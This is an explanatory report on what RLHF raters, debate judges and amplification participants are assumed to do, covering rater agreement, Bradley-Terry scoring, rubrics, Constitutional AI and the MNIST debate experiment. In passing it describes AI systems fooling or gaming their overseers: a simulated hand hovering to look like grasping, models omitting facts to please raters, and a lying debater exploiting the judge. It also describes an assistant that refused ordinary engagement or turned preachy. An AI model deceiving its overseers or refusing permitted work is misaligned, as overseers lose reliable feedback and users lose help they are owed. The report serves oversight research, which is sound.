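# What the human is assumed to do in feedback training, debate and amplification

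## The supervision problem and three questions about the human

Developers use human judgement to teach AI models which of their outputs are good. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. That makes it fluent, but it can still be unhelpful or wrong, so developers train it further. Much of this later training has relied on people who read the model's outputs and say whether an output is acceptable, or which of two is better. The quality of the finished system depends partly on how well these people judge.

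The human has a different job in each method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a human rater compares or scores a model's outputs so that a second model can learn to predict human preferences. In debate, a human judge hears two AI systems argue for opposing answers and decides which is right. In amplification, the human splits a hard question into pieces that AI assistants answer. RLHF is a routine step in building chatbots, while the other two remain research proposals. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols of this kind in production.

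### From a judgement to a training signal

Any training method needs a way to measure how well the model is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this the training signal. For some tasks a program can generate the signal, for example by checking who won a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people often supply the signal instead.

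In the basic training loop, the model produces an output, a person assesses it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outputs like the approved ones become more likely. This loop repeats, often thousands of times. People usually assess only a sample of the outputs, and a model trained on their judgements assesses the rest.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors had to recognize a backflip when they saw one, but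 they did not have to be experts or be able to make a robot do one.

In such a comparison, the model receives only the person's verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, observes that this verdict carries about one bit of information, however hard the person thought about it. Training therefore moves the model towards whatever wins approval, even when that differs from what is good. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the well-known example of an AI system that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover a simulated hand in front of it, which fooled the people assessing it. Nobody designed this trick, but training reinforced it because it earned good ratings.

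### What scalable oversight means

Researchers call the problem of supervising well beyond the point where people can easily check the results *scalable oversight*. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who explain it with a fictional robot that cleans offices. The designers want to know roughly how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased on seeing the office and whether there is dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot its true reward, based on careful evaluation, on only a small share of its attempts. The robot would have to learn which quick signals predict that reward and when they stop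 doing so. They also proposed an experiment that would supply the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts and test whether learning was nearly as fast as with the reward on every attempt.

In this version, careful human evaluation is correct but takes too much time, so unlimited hours would solve the problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task calls for. More hours may not help there, because the reader lacks something the system has.

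Shah and colleagues, who use the name amplified oversight, give the most exact statement of the goal. A person's feedback on a superhuman system's output should be as good as it would be if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. No real person meets either condition, so a method succeeds to the extent that an ordinary person with limited time and information gives the verdict this idealised person would have given.

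BlueDot Impact notes that the field has no settled list of scalable oversight techniques. Here the term covers methods meant to keep human supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Debate and amplification fit this definition, and both try to improve on plain RLHF, which gives the rater no help.

### Why people cannot check some outputs

The most obvious obstacle is time. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could verify one, but verifying every training example would be too expensive. Another obstacle is lack of skill, which extra time does not fix. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that when AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, proposes a move in Go, only a player of roughly its own strength can judge the move directly.

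Even experts with plenty of time fail at some tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in consistent ways, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. The paper gives a historical parallel in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without evidence.

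It is less clear how much of this is already a practical problem. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people hired to look at chatbot responses could usually tell good ones from bad, but that eventually they would no longer be able to. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues listed compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of leading models, though they still thought many such errors were relatively easy to catch.

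### The bridge report

Suppose an engineering firm asks a model whether a 200-page report supports a proposed bridge design. The model answers that it does and adds a clear one-page summary. But a table on page 140 lists loads on one pier that exceed the pier's capacity in the design. The answer is wrong, and a person has to give feedback on it.

A person could read the whole report once. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a 5,000-word story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At 400 words a page, the report is 80,000 words long and would take four to eight hours at that pace, though tables of loads are slower to read than fiction. In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for a task, which is less than an hour's work at five seconds each. Judging 700 different reports of this length would take between 2,800 and 5,600 hours.

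Christiano and colleagues explain amplification with a similar example, a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks. In both examples, most of the work is finding the relevant passage. Someone who already has page 140 open needs a few minutes and enough engineering knowledge to read the table. If the person approves the answer, training reinforces it whether the model overlooked the table or left it out to make the answer more pleasing.

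This case is fairly easy because page 140 settles it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety assessments that pool many studies with shared assumptions. In such an assessment, every study can be sound within its stated uncertainty and the conclusion can still be wrong, with no single page that reveals the error.

### Three questions

**What must the human know?** Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by difficulty. On the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, as an engineer who could write the bridge report can. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, like an engineer who could read the report and spot a bad conclusion. On tasks harder still, the person cannot judge the result even when they see it, unless something points out its flaws, and perhaps the flaws in the objections too. Most people are in this third position with the bridge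 report, though many of them could follow a short argument about a single table. The *expertise gap* is the distance between what the system knows or can do and what its supervisor knows or can do. The methods differ in how wide they assume this gap can grow before the human's verdict is no longer useful.

**How reliable must they be, and does it matter how they err?** The type of error matters a great deal. Random errors cancel out as judgements add up. If each rater judges the bridge answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their method by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the human responds at random.

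Systematic errors go in the same direction each time. If every rater skips the tables, 25 raters will approve the wrong answer as readily as one. Raters may also favour longer answers, as Shah and colleagues suggest, especially when they are tired or find the content hard to assess. Evaluators seldom start without some belief about which answer is likely, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes of debate judges. Training makes the problem worse because it selects for approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues argue.

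**Do they take part in the reasoning, or only assess it?** A rater sees finished work, and a debate judge sees arguments that the debaters chose. In amplification, the person decides which smaller questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues hold that the goal of the task is implicit in those decisions, with no outside measure of a good answer. The human's mistakes therefore enter at a different point. A judge can misread the table on page 140, whereas a participant can fail to ask about loads, in which case no assistant looks for the table.

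The roles are harder to tell apart once the cost of human labor is considered, because both 2018 proposals expect a trained model to imitate the human for most of the work. In debate the model predicts the judge's verdicts, and in amplification it predicts the person's subquestions and final answers. "The human" in these schemes is therefore often a model trained on a smaller number of real decisions, and it is likely to repeat the real person's consistent mistakes. Shah and colleagues call the form of human involvement an open question.

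### Training and deployment

People also supervise AI systems that are already in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this oversight as a control and safety layer meant to make harm rarer and less severe. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a user who, like the engineer who signs off the bridge, must decide whether to accept one answer from a model that has finished training.

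Mistakes have different effects in the two jobs. One wrong sign-off may bring down a bridge. One wrong rating among thousands may do very little, but a habit in how the person rates affects every later report, because the model learns from it. Irving and colleagues treat alignment, the task of bringing a system's behaviour into line with human goals, as a problem for training time because they think a trained system's incentives are hard to repair. In their scheme, the finished system can answer without a debate or a judge.

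This report is about supervision during training, but much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge single answers from a model that does not change. These experiments measure whether the judgments are accurate, but not what a model would learn from them.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate and amplification protocols assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each small piece of the problem. Beyond that, feedback training, debate and amplification make quite different assumptions about the person.

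| | Rater (RLHF) | Judge (debate) | Participant (amplification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What must the human know?** | Enough to recognise the better output, without being able to produce it | Enough to settle a narrow point once the debaters have reduced the dispute to it | Enough to split a question into useful parts and combine the answers |
| **How reliable must they be, and how may they err?** | Right more often than wrong, with errors mostly random | Right on the narrow point, and harder to fool with a lie than to convince with its refutation | Right on each small step, with errors that do not build up as answers combine |
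| **Do they take part in the reasoning?** | No. They assess finished outputs | No. They assess arguments that the debaters choose | Yes. They choose the subquestions and decide how the answers fit together |

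## The human as rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater compares two pieces of finished work and picks one. The method still follows the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, so their experiments illustrate what the person contributes and what must be supplied mathematically.

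### The procedure

In those experiments, an agent (the model being trained) acted in a simulated world while software cut its behaviour into short clips. A rater compared two clips at a time and answered left, right, tie or "can't tell". A separate neural network, the reward model, learned from these answers to score every clip, giving higher scores to the ones people preferred. The agent was trained at the same time, with the reward model's scores replacing human judgments. As the agent's behaviour changed, raters compared new clips and the reward model kept learning from their answers.

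The reward model scored nearly all of the agent's behaviour, and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, far more than the robot tasks. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. To use the raters' time well, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

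The rater has to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent then began behaving in ways that no one had judged.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, so a single ranking could provide up to 36 pairwise comparisons. In the last step, the researchers trained the model to produce outputs that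 the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

### From choices to scores

A rater supplies a choice and the training algorithm needs a number. The usual link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

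P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. With equal scores the chance is 50 per cent, and with a gap of three points it is 95 per cent. The chance depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

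Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the unknown scores from the raters' recorded choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until the predicted chances fit those choices as closely as possible. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is one point. If all 100 choose A, the formula alone gives no finite gap, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The raters' inconsistency is therefore the only thing in the data that indicates how much better A is.

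Real people also make mistakes on easy pairs, but under the plain formula such mistakes are very unlikely. At a gap of five points, a rater has a 0.7 per cent chance of picking the worse clip, so one careless click on an obvious pair would change the scores a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, reasoning that a person's error rate does not fall to zero however obvious the difference is. The predicted chance P becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never rises above 95 per cent, and the chance of a mistake at a gap of five points rises to 5.6 per cent.

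### What the formula takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the Bradley–Terry model requires. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A single number must capture everything the rater cares about. The chance of each choice must depend only on the difference between two such numbers, and it must not matter which rater is choosing. The guide adds that real preferences often break these conditions.

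The assumption that a single number can express a rater's preference is the easiest to doubt. For *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys, experts compared pairs of systems separately on outline and on content. An expert who preferred one system's outline also preferred its content only 69 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, a rater asked to name one overall winner would have to weigh outline against content, and might not weigh them the same way each time. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons.

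A circle can also appear when every rater is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters and three answers. One rater ranks them C, A, B, another A, B, C, and the last B, C, A. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it assigns a 50% probability to each choice even though every rater had clear preferences.

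Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise, so the majority wins when people really want different things. They also point out that a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. In their example, a rater always sees that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise thinks B is worth nothing. The rater picks A in 60 per cent of comparisons, even though B seems to be worth 4 on average.

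The assumption that choices get noisier as the options get closer is better supported. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80 per cent on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. For that kind of task, much of the disagreement was probably due to oversight or misreading, the sort of error the formula handles well.

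It handles errors that depend on the output's content much less well. Suppose the model produces two answers about the bridge report. One approves the design in a clear page. The other is longer and harder to follow, and warns that the table on page 140 shows a pier carrying more than its capacity. Most raters do not open page 140, and 80 out of 100 pick the first answer. The formula turns this into a lead of about 1.4 points for the wrong answer. The allowance for random answers does not help, because it assumes that careless choices are split evenly between the two answers, while these errors all favor the first. As a result, raters who don't read tables have the same effect on the reward model as raters who prefer answers that ignore them.

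### The case for the rater

The best argument for using people as raters is that the job is easy. They can recognise a good result that they could not have produced, even without a theory of what makes it good. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They made the comparisons themselves instead of using contractors, but almost anyone could have made them. Writing a formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles and forces is much harder, and the researchers were unsure how to do it.

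The alternative to human judgement is usually a handwritten formula, and such formulas go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. Casper and colleagues, who mostly catalogue the method's faults, grant that learning from people can reduce this problem. The 2017 experiments provide some direct evidence for this. On tasks with a true score, the researchers compared real raters with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip. On the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. For one four-legged robot it was better, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent learned from this more quickly than from the game's own score, which a beginner hardly ever earns. On the game Qbert, however,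 human feedback never got the agent past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

Comparing is also easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. This makes sense because someone rating a robot's movement out of ten would have to apply the same standard 600 clips later.

The gains were large for language models: raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether they had fitted the model only to the tastes of a few contractors. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of raters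 in the held-out group 69.6 per cent of the time, so most of what they had learned was common to all the raters.

InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the rate of invented information fell from 41 to 21 per cent. But these raters could check the answers because the prompts were short. Prompts in the comparison data averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest had about 2,000. Success on them is weak evidence about how the method would work on an 80,000-word bridge report.

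The claim that raters need no theory of their own values needs qualifying, because someone else had often supplied one. The contractors of 2017 had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen", followed by a guide to what counted as better. For one robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. In that case the researchers already knew the true score and were describing it in words. But raters of language models have also worked from written rules, and those rules have grown longer.

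### Who the raters have been

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of the method to text. The researchers hired raters through the data company Scale AI and gave them instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The raters picked the best of four samples, and their choice matched the researchers' 38 per cent of the time for sentiment and 46 per cent for summaries, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The paper warns against testing a finished model with the same group of raters who trained it, since high ratings from them show only that the model has learned to please them.

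Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. They chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often a candidate ranked outputs as the researchers did, with a rough cutoff at 75 per cent. Of the nineteen raters who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American, at 17 per cent. The researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that this arrangement aligned the model to the preferences of these particular people, who were doing a paid job under instructions that OpenAI had written.

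The raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, which had not taken the screening test or produced training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so the agreement was not just due to screening. Casper and colleagues report a range of 63 to 77 per cent across three such projects. Raters can be fairly accurate and still agree this little. If two people each pick the better output 84 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 73 per cent of pairs. But people who share a mistake also agree, so a rate of 73 per cent could result from many combinations of skill and shared error.

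Using more raters per comparison would reduce the random part of rater error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the researchers were always right and the raters' errors were independent, the majority should have reached about 81 per cent. Mistakes shared among the raters or slips by the researchers could explain the shortfall. The InstructGPT team had only one person judge most comparisons, to save money.

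The results depended on the raters' instructions as well as on who the raters were. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They were also told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with clear answers. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately.

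Since then the companies have hired many more people and asked for more expertise. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the industry began to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was an exception, because a program can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what good work in their fields looks like. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

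The jobs vary a lot. A writer whom the feature calls Katya joined several hundred people at Mercor who wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. One such task took hours, whereas comparing robot clips had taken a few seconds. In her next assignment, which was closer to the old role, she assessed real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Journalists interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* had similar experiences. One, at xAI, traced how the chatbot Grok had arrived at its answers and corrected facts it had made up, which goes further than assessing the finished text.

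People still rate ordinary chatbot replies. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, a contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies. Under one instruction guide, replies should reflect the user's intent, give accurate help and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The work also aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

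InstructGPT's raters had to guess the user's intention from the prompt alone. Project Lily's contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier activity, and they have to write down their guess, so a reviewer could catch a misreading. Their critiques also carry far more information than a choice between two replies. But none of this gives them more knowledge of the subject. A contractor who reads a chat about the bridge report may understand that the user wants to know if the design is safe and still not know whether it is.

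A company also cannot be sure that the judgement is human. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of the "thousands and thousands" of contractors OpenAI uses have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### From comparing outputs to writing the rules

Katya's list of criteria is part of a change in the rater's role that began some years earlier. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant without any human ratings of harm. The company's earlier raters had favoured evasive replies to troubling questions, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused to engage. Anthropic replaced these ratings with 16 short written principles. One is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

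The principles are used twice in training. First, a model writes a reply to a provocative prompt, criticises the reply in the light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train a model on the rewritten replies. Then a model receives a conversation, two possible replies and one principle picked at random, and chooses between the replies. The probability it gives to each reply becomes the label, so a reply given 70 per cent is labelled 0.7. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 of these comparisons and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train one reward model. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

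People therefore still judged helpfulness, and they tested the resulting models for both helpfulness and harm in more than 18,000 comparisons. They no longer supplied the harm labels used in training. One reason for the change was cost. Another was that anyone can read 16 principles and disagree with them, while tens of thousands of labels are too many for a person to read and summarise. Principles are also quicker to correct. Models that trained for too long became preachy, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", and their behaviour seemed to improve when the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. With human raters, the researchers would have needed new instructions and then a new set of labels.

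Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from a change of instructions. The raters in the final comparison were told to prefer replies that engage with the question, while those who produced the older human labels were not. The experiment shows that a model can apply written principles well enough for its judgments to be used in training, but it is not a clean comparison of human and machine raters.

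The 16 principles applied to every conversation, whereas a rubric, or scoring guide, usually covers a single question and lists what a good answer to it should contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians created, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. A model, originally GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, decides whether each new answer meets each criterion. To test such graders, OpenAI also released 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, according to *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models.

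HealthBench uses rubrics for testing, but they can also supply the training signal. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model score answers against a rubric for each question and used the score as the reward. The best version improved HealthBench results by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, over training in which a model gave each answer only an overall rating. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys the many projects that have followed on tasks where no program can check the answer, some with criteria written by experts. Writing these rubrics is highly skilled and secretive work, which Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing a bar exam for lawyers.

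According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), good grading depends almost entirely on the rubric. Small models that had a rubric to follow graded about as well as large ones. Someone had to give the graders the right answer, but they hardly needed the detailed criteria. Their reliability was 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.880 with the full rubric, where 1 would mean that differences in score came entirely from the answers and not from the graders.

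The choice of grader can matter a good deal when the criteria leave more room for interpretation. *MeditronFO* kept the physicians' criteria in HealthBench but used a different grading model, which scored the same system 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published result, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions.

### Stating approval in advance

A rater reacts to something that already exists, so they can recognise a good backflip, for example, without having to define one. Someone who writes a principle or a rubric loses part of this advantage, because they have to define what is good and predict what they would approve of in answers they have not seen.

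An expert who writes criteria instead of rating each answer has time to think. A physician can spend an afternoon on the criteria for one question, discuss them with colleagues, and then have a model apply them to thousands of answers. Because the criteria are written down, other people can find and challenge a bad one more easily than they could a bad habit spread across thousands of ratings.

Omissions are harder to see. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) started with a rubric and refined it using experts' comments on actual pieces of work. The refined version gained criteria on matters such as how a text was organised and how well it drew the literature together, though it also tended to pick up some that did not belong. Some of what the experts wanted came out only when they had a draft in front of them. Standards also differ between fields. When experts for *SurveyLens* chose among three kinds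 of rubric, they picked the one adapted to their own discipline 85 per cent of the time, so a general rubric is a poor substitute for a specialist's. Experts can put some of this knowledge into words. A German journalist who spoke to the Reuters Institute spent a year and a half writing rules for an AI editing tool. Even the convention that a news story puts the most important facts first, which every reporter knows, had to be spelled out for the tool.

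Other raters can outvote one rater's mistake, but a gap in a rubric causes a systematic error because every answer graded with it goes unchecked for what the rubric omits.

An engineer could write a rubric for the bridge question that says a correct answer must report the overloaded pier on page 140, and even a small model could then grade answers reliably. But the engineer would first have to spend hours reading the report to find the pier. Reading once per report instead of once per answer saves time only if the developer wants to grade several answers about the same bridge. A general rule that an answer must compare every load in the report with the capacity of the part that carries it would avoid the reading. An engineer can write that rule in a minute, and it would catch this mistake if the grading model can do the comparison. It would not catch a soil survey from the wrong river bank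 in a report whose loads are all within limits, unless the engineer had thought of that as well.

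## The human as judge in debate

In debate, a second AI system looks for faults in an answer, because training rewards it for exposing them. The human has to decide only whether those faults are real, whereas an engineer who writes a rubric has to foresee what might be wrong with an answer.

### The game

Irving and colleagues set out the rules of debate in 2018. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training makes each system better at winning.

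In the bridge case, debater A answers that the report supports the design. Debater B disagrees and cites the overloaded pier in the table on page 140. A replies that the loads in the table already include a safety margin, so the pier can carry the real ones. B quotes a note on page 12 that tells readers to add the margin themselves. If A has no answer, the judge can settle the question by reading two of the report's 200 pages.

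The rules differ from those of a debating contest. Neither system has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. A debater wins by refuting one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves others unanswered, and loses if it switches to a new answer halfway through. The judge has to wait until the debate ends before deciding, because someone who stopped reading as soon as the answer seemed obvious might have sided with B after page 140, or with A after the reply about the margin. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

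### How one line of argument can settle a large question

A debate follows a single line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones. Irving and colleagues use a debate about counting prime numbers to explain why this can be enough. In a small version, the debaters count the primes between 0 and 15, of which there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose debater A claims that there are seven. A must then give counts for each half of the range that add up to seven, so at least one count is wrong. Debater B points to a half with a wrong count, A splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number is left.

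```
0–15: A claims 7 (really 6)
├── 0–7: A claims 4 (correct)
└── 8–15: A claims 3 (really 2)        <- B challenges
    ├── 8–11: A claims 1 (correct)
    └── 12–15: A claims 2 (really 1)   <- B challenges
        ├── 12–13: A claims 1 (correct)
        └── 14–15: A claims 1 (really 0)   <- B challenges
            ├── 14: not prime (correct)
            └── 15: prime              <- the judge checks this
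```

The judge checks that the numbers add up at each split and, at the end, that 15 is 3 times 5, without ever counting the primes. Every split halves the range, so a debate about the first billion numbers needs only about 30 splits. The unopened branches still matter, because B could have challenged any of them. If A had said six, B would have had no wrong half to point to, so A does best by giving the right count at the start.

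Irving and colleagues generalised this with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains problems that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. A quick program that only checks proposed answers can supervise problems in NP. If the same kind of program judges a debate between two perfect players, it can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

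The theorem shows that a judge far weaker than the debaters can still reward the right answer, but it does not show that a person can be that judge. The judge in the proof is a program that applies a fixed rule without mistakes. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so B always knows which half is wrong. The problem must also split into parts that recombine exactly, as counts do, and it is unclear how to split a question like "Is this bridge safe?" in that way. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only".

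### A first test on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all. The judge saw only those pixels and chose whichever of the two digits fitted them better. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and the debaters were search programs that could test moves on the judge in advance.

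When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When it saw six pixels from a debate, it sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Some of this gain came from an easier task, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but only two in the debate. A harder version of the debate gives a fairer comparison. In that version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, which is still higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

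The judge's remaining errors were more concentrated than with random pixels. The liar found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting. The best evidence against an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not show it. A debater that searches for winning moves will find such a limit on what the judge can see, even if the limit rarely matters when evidence is picked at random.

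### What the judge has to be like

No human judged those images. Debate can work with a human judge only if the judge wants the truth and can assess a single narrow claim. It must also be harder to defend a lie in front of them than to refute it.

The theory assumes that the judge wants the truth and has no stake in the result. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as a parameter of the game instead of a player. But a real engineer whose firm has already ordered the steel may prefer to hear that the design is sound. Even people with no such interest tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues worry about this because B's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, however, Irving and Askell (2019)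 argue that a biased judge may be good enough if they change their mind once someone points out the bias. That is easier to expect of an engineer looking at a table of loads than of someone judging a moral question they care about.

Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to something a person fully understood. Sometimes the judge can decide without full understanding. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. If the debaters agree on three premises and disagree only about whether a conclusion follows from them, the judge may be able to check the logic without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and leave open whether people can reliably judge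 this way.

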